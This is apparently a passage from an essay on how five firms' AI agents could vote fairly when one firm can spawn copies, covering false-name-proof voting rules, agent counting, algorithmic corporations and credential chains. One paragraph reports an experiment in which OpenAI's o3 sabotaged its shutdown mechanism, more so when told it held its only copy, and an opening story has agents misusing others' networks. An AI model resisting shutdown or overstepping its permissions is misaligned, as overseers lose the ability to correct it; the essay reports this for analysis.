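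The chance can neither rise nor fall, so once A has one vote, further votes for A don't change it. The same is true of B, so *p*(*a*, *b*) equals *p*(1, 1) whenever each option has at least one vote. If the rule also treats the options equally, swapping their names must swap their chances. Then *p*(1, 1) = 1 − *p*(1, 1), so *p*(1, 1) = ½, and each option has an even chance of winning whenever the vote is divided.

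A rule that ignores control counts one firm's thirteen agents the same as thirteen independent voters, so the firm can obtain as much influence as the rule would give those voters, without anyone cheating.

The one case left open is a unanimous vote, where *p*(1, 0) can be anything from ½ to 1. The sensible choice is 1, which gives what Conitzer and Yokoo call the unanimity rule. Under this rule, an option wins if it gets every vote, and otherwise a fair coin decides. They point out that a hundred votes against one still lead to a coin flip, and that no false-name-proof rule comes closer to majority voting.

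Suppose the other four firms want A and the fifth wants B. Under the unanimity rule, B has a 50% chance whether the fifth firm has one agent or thirteen, so the firm gains nothing by spawning more. But the rule already favors it compared with a majority vote, which it would lose four to one if each firm had one agent. Because a lone dissenter has an even chance in every decision, a firm that wanted to obstruct the others could contest all of them.

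The firms can avoid the coin by giving up equal treatment of the options. If A is a proposal and B the status quo, the arrangement that stays in force if the proposal fails, they may set *p*(1, 1) to 0. The proposal then passes only if nobody opposes it. Each firm has a veto, and thirteen agents can veto no more than one can. Setting *p*(1, 1) to 1 instead would let any single supporter carry a proposal. A veto is tolerable for changing a contract among five firms, but it would be a poor way to make everyday decisions. (Supermajorities short of unanimity do not escape the proof.)

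### More options and weaker conditions

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proved the general theorem for any number of options and voters who rank them all. He calls a rule anonymity-proof if voting never hurts the voter and casting extra votes never helps, even when they differ from the voter's own. He then describes every such rule that treats the options alike. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random, regardless of the votes. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every ballot ranks the same one higher, that option wins. If the ballots disagree, a fair coin flip decides between the two.

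These rules become less responsive as the number of options grows. With three options, two of the three possible pairs include A. Even if all five firms rank A first, A wins at most two times in three, because the rule may draw B and C. With ten options, a unanimous favourite wins at most one time in five. If four firms rank the three options A, B, C and the fifth ranks them C, B, A, the fifth firm's ballot creates a disagreement about every pair, and each option has a one-in-three chance of winning.

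If false names were impossible, the firms could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Conitzer and Yokoo note that an older theorem by Allan Gibbard permits this rule, under which nobody gains by voting insincerely. To protect the rule against extra identities, the firms would have to require unanimity instead of a majority.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) uses a weaker condition than Conitzer's, requiring only that nobody gain by casting exact duplicates of their own vote. It still finds that a duplicate can never change the result if, in addition, nobody can lose by voting. Since the original voter must not gain from the duplicate, the result without it is at least as good for that voter. Since the duplicate, treated as another voter with the same preferences, must not lose by voting, the result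 with it is also at least as good. The voter is never indifferent between two different results, so the results must be the same.

They derive from this that the rule must treat all voters alike, which earlier work had mostly assumed. The firms therefore cannot name five privileged accounts. Bonifacio and Fioravanti consider a rule that follows one public figure's vote on a platform such as X. If that person has no account, someone else can open one in their name and gain that influence. The five firms could protect named accounts only by verifying who holds them, which requires an identity system.

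They also prove that no rule without randomness can both meet their two conditions and treat the options alike. When two voters want opposite things, such a rule has to favour one of the voters or one of the options.

The weaker condition permits some initially attractive rules, including one that a firm can exploit by telling its agents to vote differently from one another. Bonifacio and Fioravanti use this rule in a proof. It applies when voters choose which items on a list to adopt, and an item passes if more than half of the distinct ballots include it. Thirteen agents that vote identically therefore count once. But suppose the fifth firm badly wants item X and hardly cares about three other items. There are eight ways to vote on those three, so eight of its agents can submit different ballots that all include X. The other firms can submit at most four ballots without X, so X passes.

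Conitzer's stricter condition excludes this rule because that condition covers copies that vote differently. Building on earlier work by Fioravanti and Massó, Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that if every set of items must be a possible result, the stricter condition leaves only rules under which each item passes either on a single vote or only by unanimity, much as in the proof for two options. Their result applies only if a voter's opinion of one item does not depend on which others pass. It would not cover five firms deciding whether to buy two computing clusters if most of them want one but not both.

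### The same result for work instead of votes

Agents on a shared platform also compete for turns to act. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Marcelo Fernandez, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studies how a system should allocate these turns, or execution slots. Fernandez calls whoever controls a group of agents an actor. If the system gives every agent an equal share regardless of who controls it, an actor with *m* of *N* agents receives *m*/*N* of the slots. The fifth firm would therefore get 13/17 of them.

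That part of the theorem is little more than addition, since it assumes equal shares. Fernandez also claims, with a brief proof, that no allocation that ignores control can guarantee actors anything closer to equality. Whatever shares the system assigns, the *m* agents with the largest shares have at least *m*/*N* between them, and a single actor might control them all. For example, serving only the five oldest agents would give each firm a fifth in the five-firm case, but it would give one firm everything if that firm had controlled all five. The system can guarantee equality between firms only by finding out which agents belong to which firm.

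Fernandez ran simulations with four honest agents and a growing number controlled by an adversary. With eight agents, the adversary took two thirds of the slots, twice its fair share, and with sixteen it took four fifths. Capping each agent's turns and serving the agents in rotation gave the same figures. A quota for each actor kept the adversary at one third however many agents it added. The simulations illustrate the formula but don't test whether a real platform could enforce such a quota. Fernandez assumes a fixed set of agents, each with a controller known to the system. Identifying the controllers is the difficult part in practice.

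The theorem is about slots rather than votes, and one firm's dominance hurts the others more in a vote. A firm with 13/17 of the slots leaves 4/17 for the others, who can still do some work, but a firm with 13/17 of the votes decides the whole question by majority and leaves the others no influence.

### If each copy costs something

The proof for two options assumes that extra identities are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) drops that assumption. In its model, a voter gains 1 if its preferred option wins and 0 if it loses. The first vote is free and each further vote costs *c*, so *c* is the cost of a copy as a fraction of the value of winning. A rule can then let extra votes raise the chance of winning, as long as each one raises it by no more than *c*.

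The best rule uses all of this allowance. If everyone agrees, their option wins. If the vote is divided and A leads, A wins with probability

½ + *c* × (A's lead over B), or 1 if that sum exceeds 1.

Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other rule satisfying their conditions gives the leading option a better chance at any count.

In the paper's example, each copy costs *c* = 0.15. If four firms vote for A and one for B, A leads by three votes and wins with probability 0.5 + 3(0.15) = 95%. The fifth firm can improve on its 5% by spawning, but each copy costs at least as much as it gains. With thirteen agents, the firm would be certain to win, but it would pay 1.80 for the twelve copies to gain 0.95. Under majority voting, it would need only four copies, costing 0.60, to turn certain defeat into certain victory.

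At *c* = 0.5, the best rule is majority voting, because one extra vote can at most turn a tie into a win. As *c* decreases, the best rule moves closer to the coin flip.

| Cost of a copy, as a share of what winning is worth | Chance that four firms beat one | Lead needed for a certain win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.15 | 95% | 4 |
| 0.05 | 65% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 53% | 50 |
| 0.001 | 50.3% | 500 |
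| 0.000001 | 50.0003% | 500,000 |
| 0 | 50% | none is enough |

AI agents are near the bottom of the table. Suppose that running an agent long enough to vote costs one cent and that the decision is worth $10,000 to the fifth firm. Then *c* is one millionth, and four firms voting against one have almost the same chance of winning as in a coin flip. Because *c* is relative to the stakes, the protection is weakest when the decision matters most. The rule has to use the lowest *c* of any voter, so the voter whose copies cost the least relative to what it could gain determines how much everyone else's votes count.

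Wagman and Conitzer show that as the number of voters grows, the probability that their rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1 for any cost *c* above zero. The rule uses chance only when the lead is below 1/(2*c*), and such close results are rare in a large electorate. But when *c* is one millionth, the lead has to be 500,000 to avoid chance, so the benefit to five firms would be negligible. An electorate split 60 to 40 would need 2.5 million members to produce that lead, and one whose members were equally likely to prefer either option would need roughly 250 billion.

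The rule is also vulnerable to voters who share costs. With *c* = 0.15 and two votes on each side, A's two supporters can agree to add one vote each. This raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also resists such agreements, but it is much less responsive, giving four firms against one a 77.5% chance of winning instead of 95%. The encouraging result for large electorates also no longer holds under this rule. If copies cost 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of voters prefer A, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in the limit.

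With three options, the model assumes that voters equally dislike the two they did not choose. Choosing the option with the most votes is then safe only if a copy costs at least two thirds of what winning is worth, because one extra vote can turn a three-way tie into a win. Wagman and Conitzer found no general formula for four or more options. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the two-option model to arbitrary costs of extra identities, but these costs can still be close to zero.

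### Fees and deposits

If copies are cheap, the firms can make them expensive, most obviously by charging a registration fee. To make majority voting safe for a decision worth $10,000 to the fifth firm, the fee would have to be $5,000 for each extra agent. If the decision were worth $1 million to another member, the fee would have to be $500,000.

In Wagman and Conitzer's model the first vote is free, which suits a website whose users already have one account each. A control-blind rule, however, cannot distinguish a firm's first agent from its thirteenth, so it has to charge for every agent. A firm to which the decision is worth $1,000 will not pay $5,000 to vote on it. Wagman and Conitzer acknowledge that once the first vote is costly, a rule can no longer ensure that voting never hurts the voter. A fee high enough to deter the member with the most at stake will exclude those with less at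 stake, and a lower fee lets members buy extra votes by creating more agents.

Organisers could bring back the members that the fee keeps out by paying agents to vote. Bonifacio and Fioravanti write that people who design voting on blockchains (the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies) try to combine costs that deter duplicate identities with explicit rewards for voting. But if every registered agent receives the reward, so does every copy. A reward of $4,000 would reduce the net cost of a $5,000 fee to $1,000, and a reward above $5,000 would give the fifth firm a profit on each copy it spawns.

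A fee also fails if there is a cheaper way to get another vote. Conitzer and Yokoo observe that in the online election of the "New Seven Wonders of the World", people could buy additional votes, but voting again from another email address was much cheaper.

Websites often require effort instead of money to register an account. A CAPTCHA, a test that is easy for people and difficult for programs, slows down anyone registering accounts by script, though the same person can still register several by hand. Conitzer also tried memory tests that a person could pass once but would find confusing the second time, but the results were far too unreliable for practical use. Neither idea suits a vote among agents, because a CAPTCHA would exclude every voter and a memory test would not confuse a new copy that has no memory of the test its original took.

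*Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* assumes that organisers can limit false names but not prevent them, and treats the number of identities each voter obtains as random. Organisers then try to make the correct result likely and to measure how far they can trust it. This approach is reasonable if most people have one account and a few have three, but it is less reassuring if one member can add thousands of agents, because that member alone may decide the vote.

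A refundable deposit costs its owner only the use of the money while someone else holds it. At 5% annual interest, a $1,000 deposit held for thirty days costs about $4. Twelve copies would cost the fifth firm about $49, though it would need $12,000 to deposit. Even though honest members get their money back, a deposit favours wealth much as a fee does, because a rich firm has the money available and a poor one may have to borrow it. The organisers could threaten to keep the deposits of agents that vote as a bloc on one owner's behalf, but they would first have to prove who the owner was.

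### Waiting periods, cut-off dates and caps

Making new copies wait to vote might work where money doesn't. *Ideas wanted*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asked how democracy could survive in a world of "ems", human minds that run as software and can be copied. One participant suggested giving copies the vote only after a moderate delay, by which time they would have diverged from the original. Another pointed out that children wait eighteen years, and their parents are free to pass on their values in the meantime.

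Others replied that an em could be designed not to diverge, and that competition would favour ems designed that way. A human child has other influences, but an agent may spend the waiting period switched off. If the agents have to keep running, the fifth firm pays thirty days' running costs and gets its majority a month later. As a participant noted, the delay would at least stop someone from multiplying just before an election and merging the copies afterwards. It would therefore help with questions put to a vote at short notice but do little about a standing majority. It also makes a genuine newcomer, such as a sixth firm with one agent, wait as long as the fifth firm's copies.

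The organisers might instead ask for proof that a copy has diverged from its parent. One participant thought a required percentage of difference would be too easy to fake. Another objected that if a government decides how much children must differ from their parents to make them vote differently, it might as well set the policy itself without a vote.

A registration cut-off limits voting to agents registered by a certain date. If the firms announce the date in advance, the fifth firm spawns more agents before it. If they choose a past date, whoever chooses it may decide the result. A date before the spawning began gives each firm one vote, but a date two generations later gives the fifth firm thirteen of seventeen votes. The earlier date looks fair only because everyone knows that the five original agents belonged to five different firms, which is information about control. The firms also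 cannot keep the old list forever without shutting out new members.

A cap on the total number of agents encourages firms to claim places before others do. If the platform admits nine agents and four belong to the other firms, the fifth firm can gain a majority by filling the remaining five places. A cap on each agent's offspring does not limit the firm's total, and a cap on each firm's agents requires someone to know which agents belong to which firm.

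Licences for copying have the same problem and may also encourage secret copying. A participant in *Ideas wanted* argued that if every copy automatically had a vote, a government would have to restrict copying severely. The participant thought the likely result was either a huge population of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld, which the government would brutally repress because any copy it recognised would gain full rights. The participant compared this with copyright, another legal limit on copying software, and thought that enforcement would end free software and open hardware.

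For the five firms, hidden copies that do work threaten the vote only if they also register as unrelated agents. A licensing system encourages agents to conceal their parentage, because an agent uses up part of its firm's allowance only if it discloses it. The platform would then know less about who controls its agents than it did before.

Another participant suggested a harsher deterrent, in which anyone who makes an illegal copy would forfeit their property and rights to that copy. Someone replied that an em has no reason to prefer the original to the copy, so it may not regard the transfer as a loss. A company, by contrast, would mind losing property to one of its agents. But this punishment would also require proof of who made the copy, and it would give property to agents that the company might still control.

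Restricting creation also conflicts with reproductive liberty. One participant in the discussion said that a world in which they could not make copies of themselves and interact with them would be "a hell". Another thought that preventing copies limits total happiness by limiting how many people there are to make happy. A third would ban active copies, for fear that one self-satisfied man would fill the solar system with copies of himself. If software minds were people, a cap on copying would restrict something close to having children, as in Calo's paradox, and protecting a voting rule would be a weak justification for that restriction.

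Today's agents have a much weaker claim to such a liberty, but their owners have an interest in starting them. The fifth firm's thirteen agents may all be doing useful work. A cap on creating agents would stop that work to protect the other firms from thirteen ballots, although the work itself does them no harm. The objection applies much less to limits on how many votes the agents bring.

### Copies of voters and copies of candidates

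Some election methods are described as clone-proof, but they deal with near-duplicate options on the ballot, not duplicate voters. Suppose three of the five firms prefer plan A and two prefer plan B. If someone adds two slightly altered versions of A and the three firms split their votes evenly among the three versions, each version gets one vote and B wins with two.

A clone-proof method prevents this. Under instant-runoff voting, for example, voters rank the plans. The plan with the fewest first preferences drops out, and each of its votes moves to that voter's next choice. The three firms' votes end up on one version of A, which wins three to two. In general, adding near-copies of a plan to the ballot does not change whether the plan or one of its copies wins, as long as voters rank them next to one another.

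Instant-runoff voting does not limit a voter with many ballots, because it takes the list of voters as given. If the fifth firm's thirteen agents all rank B first, B has 13 of 17 first preferences and wins in the first round.

Conitzer's rules have the opposite weakness. They draw a pair of options at random, so adding options changes the odds. If four firms prefer A and the fifth prefers B, each option has a 50% chance. If the fifth firm then adds two copies of B to the ballot, three of the six possible pairs include A, and a coin flip decides each of those three. A's chance falls to 25%.

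The two kinds of copying combine when agents stand for election as well as vote, for instance to choose a coordinator. Suppose all seventeen agents stand and each firm ranks its own agents first. Under a rule that draws two candidates at random and tosses a coin if the voters disagree, the fifth firm's extra ballots have no effect, but its extra candidates still help it. Of the 136 possible pairs, 78 contain two of its agents, so one of them is certain to win. Another 52 contain one of its agents, which has an even chance. The firm's probability of winning is (78 + 26)/136, or 13/17, the same 76% as under headcount voting.

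## What counts as one agent, and who controls it

A voting rule that ignores who controls each agent cannot stop a firm from multiplying its votes by creating more agents. Before the five firms count any ballots, they need to decide what counts as one agent and have records that connect each agent to whoever directs it. Legal scholars have begun to work on both problems because someone harmed by an AI agent needs to know whom to sue.

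### Five ways to count the same agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A phone app offers to speed up a slow home internet connection, and the owner taps "Yes". The app's agent, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself. Some copies measure the network, and others consult a service built on GPT-7. Small, cheap agents running on Qwen, a Chinese open-source model, examine the router and nearby access points. Alexa, Amazon's home assistant, coordinates with them and reports after twenty minutes that the connection could be 60% better.

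Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, which the FBI agents say is a federal crime. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with its own AI agents, and something identifying itself as a particular build of Claude had approved one of the routes. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the system that called itself Claude as theirs. The two law professors and the philosopher who tell this story ask how many AI actors are in it, and the answer depends on what counts as one actor.

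| Unit of count | The household | The five firms | A cheap way to add a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 or 5 | 1 to 5 | Retrain the model slightly |
| Running instance | More than 20 | 17 | Start another instance |
| Persistent memory or role | 4 to more than 20 | 5 to 17 | Split the memory |
| Lineage | At least 4 | 5 | Launch a second root |
| Principal | 2 or 3 | 5 | Register another company |

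The number of models has little to do with what each firm wants. If all five firms rent the same model from one supplier, they share one vote and have no way of deciding who casts it. It is also unclear what counts as one model. Arbel and colleagues mention that Alexa now runs on a customised Claude, so it is debatable whether the household has four models or five. The fifth firm could make twelve slightly retrained versions of its model and claim thirteen votes.

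Headcount voting gives each running instance one vote. By that count, the household has eighteen Claudes, or nineteen if the mysterious one came from elsewhere, plus all the others. But a single conversation can move between chips on different continents, so even an instance isn't a physical thing like a human body.

Counting agents by memory or role is closer to how people talk. An agent that handles a company's purchasing may run as a hundred short sessions that share one set of notes, and most people would call it one agent. In the story, the count is about four if only the phone assistant, Alexa, the GPT-7 service and MeshBoost keep lasting notes, but far higher if every copy keeps its own. But the firm decides how many sets of notes there are, and it can easily divide one folder into thirteen.

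Counting by lineage groups the household's Claude with its copies and the Qwen agents it delegated to. In the five-firm case, it reduces the fifth firm's thirteen agents to one unit, but the firm can launch four more root agents itself, which gives it five of nine lineages.

Counting principals closes that gap, because all five roots act for the same firm. The household has one principal for most of its agents, another for MeshBoost, and perhaps a third if the company behind the GPT-7 service acts for itself rather than for the householder. The principal is the best of the five units for a vote among firms, but it is also the only one that nobody can identify by looking at the software.

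Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an alternative version of their story. One person removes the safeguards from a GPT-7 agent and tells it to take over home networks. That agent starts fifteen Qwen agents, which set a trap for an innocent Claude. In this version, the Qwen agents belong to somebody else's lineage and serve a different principal, although the householder might find the same names in the logs.

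### Forks, merges and mixed models

Someone who copies an agent can copy the model alone, the model with its instructions, or the entire conversation as well. After a complete copy, both agents have the same past and an equal claim to be the original. Philosophers disagree about such cases, but a voting rule doesn't need to settle them if both copies stay in one lineage. If the fifth firm then sells one copy to the first firm, the copy's principal changes but its ancestry doesn't. This is another reason to use lineage as evidence of control and not as the unit.

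Two agents can also merge, for example by pooling their notes and continuing as one program. This is harmless within a lineage. But if the first and second firms merge their agents into one that works for both, and the merged agent counts as one lineage, the firms lose a vote by cooperating. Counting by principal avoids this, because each firm keeps its vote and the shared agent can cast both as instructed.

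The records must then allow an agent to have two parents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that stores permissions as a network instead of a family tree. If one firm withdraws its permission, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent permission remains. That makes sense for access to a file, but in an election the agent should lose the vote of the firm that withdrew.

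Agents built from several models are a problem mainly for rules that count models. An agent might plan with one company's model and check its work with another's, and its operator may later replace both models, rewrite its instructions and clear its memory. Under such a rule, each replacement model would count as a new member, whereas a lineage record can continue as long as the operator carries it over.

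### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent identity that people may want to establish. Thin identity connects an agent's actions to a human principal, much as "know your customer" rules require a bank to find out who is behind an account. Thick identity tells agents apart by sorting AI systems into lasting units with stable and coherent goals.

They want thick identity because suing the human will often do little good. If a Walmart employee murders people, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable, since the employee knew of the plan and could easily have stopped it. An AI agent may similarly cause harm that its principal didn't order and couldn't foresee. The law could deter such an agent by taking away money or computing power that it needs for its goals. Deterrence doesn't require the agent to be conscious, but the penalty has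 to fall on the agent that caused the harm.

They explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law must treat them as two people. But suppose each twin is satisfied if either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her own property to Betty before a court can seize it, so the law must treat the twins as one person to deter them.

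Agents should not have to share one vote just because they have the same goals. Human twins with identical politics rightly have two votes. If votes followed thick identity, two of the five firms that independently want the same thing might be merged into one member because they agree. The objection to the fifth firm's thirteen agents is that the firm produced their agreement, and thin identity is enough to show that. Thick identity would matter more if agents were members in their own right.

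Nobody can yet reliably measure whether AI models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often if the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models do care about their copies. The evidence is weak, because a change of wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons, and a model that resists shutdown won't necessarily vote the same way as its copies.

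### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to provide both kinds of identity. Humans own it, AI agents run it, and it has legal personality like other companies.

The owners first disclose who they are and register the A-corp. Later changes of ownership take effect only when they appear in a public record, as with sales of land. The registry gives the A-corp a unique number and publishes its public key, one of a pair of linked codes. Whoever has the other, the private key, can sign messages with it, and anyone can check those signatures using the public key.

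An AI manager receives the private key, and whatever it signs is legally an act of the A-corp, including contracts, payments and lawsuit settlements. The manager can also issue tokens to subordinate agents, which are signed permissions with limits on time, money or type of action. In one example, Claude manages A-corp number 47291 for the household. It lets one copy of itself inspect the network settings but not change them, lets another look into outside services but not pay for them, and lets a third spend up to $100. The GPT-7 service may only read the settings. A bank can check such a token in a fraction of a second, without knowing whether it is dealing with the same agent as yesterday.

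The A-corp would be liable for everything its agents do under its credentials. It could not argue, as an ordinary company sometimes can about an employee, that an agent acted outside its job, because the law would not recognise the agents inside it as separate. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, although a court could make them pay more in cases such as fraud.

Arbel and colleagues think that registration should eventually be compulsory for agents that deal with the public. A fraudster has no reason to register voluntarily, and a pedestrian hit by an automated vehicle never had the chance to check its credentials. A voting platform can enforce registration more easily than a government can, because it can refuse the ballot of any agent without a valid credential.

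### Whether shared resources sort agents into units

None of these steps separates agents by their goals, but Arbel and colleagues expect that to happen without anyone organising it. Any agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and it cannot run without computing power. The A-corp owns both, so its manager has good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals.

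They imagine one Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent manages the A-corp, it might let the Copenhagen agent research taxis to the airport but not buy tickets, then widen its permissions as trust grows. The Copenhagen agent may accept these terms because it can achieve nothing without resources. Managers will sometimes trust the wrong agents, and an A-corp whose agents work against one another will waste its money and close. On this argument, the A-corps that survive will each pursue a coherent set of goals, even though nobody outside knows how many agents they contain.

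The argument is plausible because ordinary companies face similar pressures, but a company with a patent, a monopoly or a patient owner can survive decades of infighting. The argument also gives no time scale, so badly run A-corps may not have gone bankrupt by the time a vote is held. In the authors' online simulation, language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. This supports the premise that agents respond to incentives, but the simulation doesn't test whether A-corps would become coherent.

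The argument has a bigger gap when applied to voting. It gives agents with different goals a reason to separate, but it gives agents with the same goal little reason to stay in one A-corp. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues consider whether agents might create a new A-corp for every instance. They think registration costs and inconvenience would prevent this, and note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to serve its customers. But AT&T would gain nothing by doing so, whereas if every A-corp had a vote, the fifth firm could win a majority by creating four more. At an assumed $500 each, these would cost $2,000, much less than the $10,000 the decision is worth.

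Resource scarcity also does little to constrain agents that exist only to vote. And Arbel and colleagues admit that an owner who dislikes the agents' goals might take the money out and close the A-corp. If owners use this power, the surviving A-corps will mostly have their owners' goals, and counting coherent A-corps will amount to counting owners.

The five firms can use the public record of ownership without accepting the theory about goals. They could give each owner one vote regardless of how many A-corps it owns. They might not need to publish the owners' names, because whoever runs the election only has to know whether two A-corps have the same owner.

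### Tracing an agent to its root

The mysterious Claude in the story identified itself by a name and build number, which any program could have copied. Signed credentials make such claims much harder to fake. Suppose the platform has verified the fifth firm and signed a credential for its root agent. Any agent that the root agent creates then needs a credential that traces back to the root agent.

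Several technical designs from 2026 check a parent agent's credentials before its child receives delegated powers. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that deal with one another over the internet, the parent requests a credential for its child from trusted software called the kernel. The kernel traces the parent's chain of credentials back to a registry and checks that the chain isn't too long and that the child would have no powers the parent lacks. The child's credential carries the same customer identifier as the parent's. *AgentKernel* (2026) makes this check part of the operating system, so an application cannot create an agent with delegated powers by itself.

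In *AgentCap* (2026), the parent signs the child's credential. To check one of the fifth firm's nine grandchild agents, the platform would verify the parent's signature on the grandchild's credential, then the root agent's signature on the parent's, and finally its own signature on the root's. Every link must be valid at the time of the check, so a successful check last week doesn't count. All thirteen of the firm's agents lead to one root, so the platform only has to verify the identities of five firms instead of investigating seventeen agents.

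Engineers designed these systems to limit what agents can do, which isn't the same as limiting how often they can vote. A child cannot receive a power that its parent lacks, but a parent with permission to vote can pass the same permission to every child. All thirteen agents could then present valid credentials and cast thirteen votes. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a mechanism closer to what an election needs. Before an agent can act, the system sets aside part of an overall limit and issues a credential that works only once. If the limit were one vote for each verified firm, the first ballot would use it up. (How the agents should share that vote is a separate matter.)

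The chain also does not show a second root that the fifth firm launches under another name. Whether the platform detects this depends on how it verified the principal behind each root.

### Names and uniqueness

A name lets the platform recognise an agent or a firm when it appears again. A fair vote also requires uniqueness, which means that nobody has a second name. Most identity systems that organisations were developing or adopting for agents in 2025 and 2026 provide only names. Reid and colleagues think the controls in their study depend on filling gaps in areas such as agent identity standards.

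SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs inside an organisation, gives a running agent a signed document that is valid for minutes and contains a name, such as that of the company's procurement agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining it with a token that lists the human principal, the agent's task, its budget and an expiry date. Together they show who authorised the agent, but they don't limit how many procurement agents a company can have.

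Payment systems have a similar limit, because merchants need to know that a payment is genuine but don't need to know how many agents the customer has. *Provable Authority* lists a protocol from Google that records a user's approval of a purchase as a signed mandate, and one from Visa that lets a merchant authenticate an agent. Researchers have also proposed adding agent credentials to OAuth and OpenID Connect, which many websites use for logins.

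Agents on blockchains can often register themselves. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the standards for Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. One draft standard creates registries for agents' identities and reputations, and another lets agents register themselves and receive a risk score from 0 to 100. Of the 13 standards aimed directly at AI agents, only 2 had become final. A good reputation might take time to build, but whoever holds one could still have other agents.

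Two broader efforts do not settle the question. The W3C, which sets web standards, has a common format for signed claims called Verifiable Credentials. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists it among the tools for what the industry calls "know your agent", along with work that NIST, the American standards agency, has begun on agent identity and authorisation. A credential in the W3C's format could certify that a firm has no other account, but the issuer would have to check this, because the format does not.

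Personhood credentials come closest to establishing uniqueness. Each one proves that its holder is a real human, and the issuer tries to give each person only one, perhaps after checking a passport or scanning an iris. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a fact without revealing the information behind it, could let the holder show, without giving their name, that they have not yet voted. Xia and colleagues mention early research that combines personhood credentials with zero-knowledge proofs.

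A person may be able to get a personhood credential from each of several issuers, so an election should accept only one issuer or make the issuers compare their lists. Personhood credentials also don't suit the five-firm case, where the members are firms. If every credential brought a vote, a firm with ten thousand employees could ask for ten thousand votes.

| Record | What it establishes | Can one party have several? |
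|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE document | Which program is running, under a name its organisation chose | Yes |
| Signed chain to a root | Which agent authorised which | Yes, by launching another root |
| Payment credentials | That a user approved a purchase or a merchant can recognise the agent | Yes |
| Ethereum agent registration | An agent's identity and reputation | Yes |
| W3C Verifiable Credential | Whatever its issuer has certified | Depends on the issuer |
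| Company registration | That a company exists | Yes, by forming another company |
| Personhood credential | That the holder is human | Not from the same issuer, if its checks work |

### How tracing fails

If the principal behind each root is verified, gaining an extra vote takes another person or company, not just another agent. Arbel and colleagues write that it is "millions of times easier" to start another AI instance than to steal a human identity or create a corporate one. They offer no measurement, but starting an instance is surely easier. Even with verification, though, the fifth firm needs only four more principals for a majority.

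A firm with one agent could control four more through straw owners, people who lend their names to something that another person controls. Four friends of the firm's director could each register an agent, prove that they are human and install whatever instructions the firm sends. All the signatures would be valid and all the credentials unique. The only evidence of common control would be a private agreement or a record of the five agents always voting the same way, which honest members may also have.

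A person could also use shell companies, which have no real business of their own, instead of friends. Arbel and colleagues note that the founding document of a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware must list the address of its registered office and the name and address of an agent who accepts legal papers, but not the owners' names. A federal law was supposed to make companies report their real owners, but by March 2025 the Treasury had exempted companies formed in the United States. A platform that looked up four such companies might therefore not learn who owned them. It would have to require the companies to name their owners and then check the answers.

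Control of an agent can also change after the platform has checked who controls it. *NostrAgent* (2026) ties each permission to one agent's public key, so another agent cannot use it, and lets the operator cancel a whole chain of permissions by revoking the one at its root. But someone who sells an agent can also hand over its private key. The credentials will still identify the seller, while the buyer decides how to vote. An A-corp has the same weakness. Its owners must record a sale of the company, but its manager can quietly give the key to another agent.

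Nobody controls an abandoned agent, but its credentials may still work. Short expiry dates help. Under *AgentKernel*, a child's credential cannot outlast its parent's, so every credential in a lineage expires by the time the root's does. This protects the vote only if a human has to renew the root's credential. If renewal is automatic, an agent might keep voting on behalf of a firm that closed years ago.

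Tracing may also lead to a company with no human in charge. Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who has argued that software can already control a legal entity through private agreements. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise companies that make decisions through a consensus algorithm.

Argentina may go further. On 29 May 2026, its government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post also by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib. Such a company would have to state in its charter that it is automated and include "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable with its own assets for harm its agents caused. President Javier Milei defended the idea in the Financial Times. Days later, the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it as giving AI a master key to financial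 and political systems.

Arbel and colleagues object that the bill doesn't provide for a registry of agents, digital keys or disclosure of the real owners, so a victim might not be able to find out which company's agents caused the harm. They have a reason to emphasise what this scheme lacks, because they are promoting a rival one. They don't claim that the companies would have no human shareholders. A company can have AI managers and human owners, as an A-corp does, and an election organiser could trace votes to the owners if someone recorded who they were.

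The five firms can deal with truly ownerless companies by denying a vote, by default, to any agent that nobody can trace to an identified person or to a firm whose owners have identified themselves. This might occasionally exclude an honest member with poor paperwork, but the reverse default would reward anyone who could hide an agent's ownership.

### Thirty-one votes in Newark

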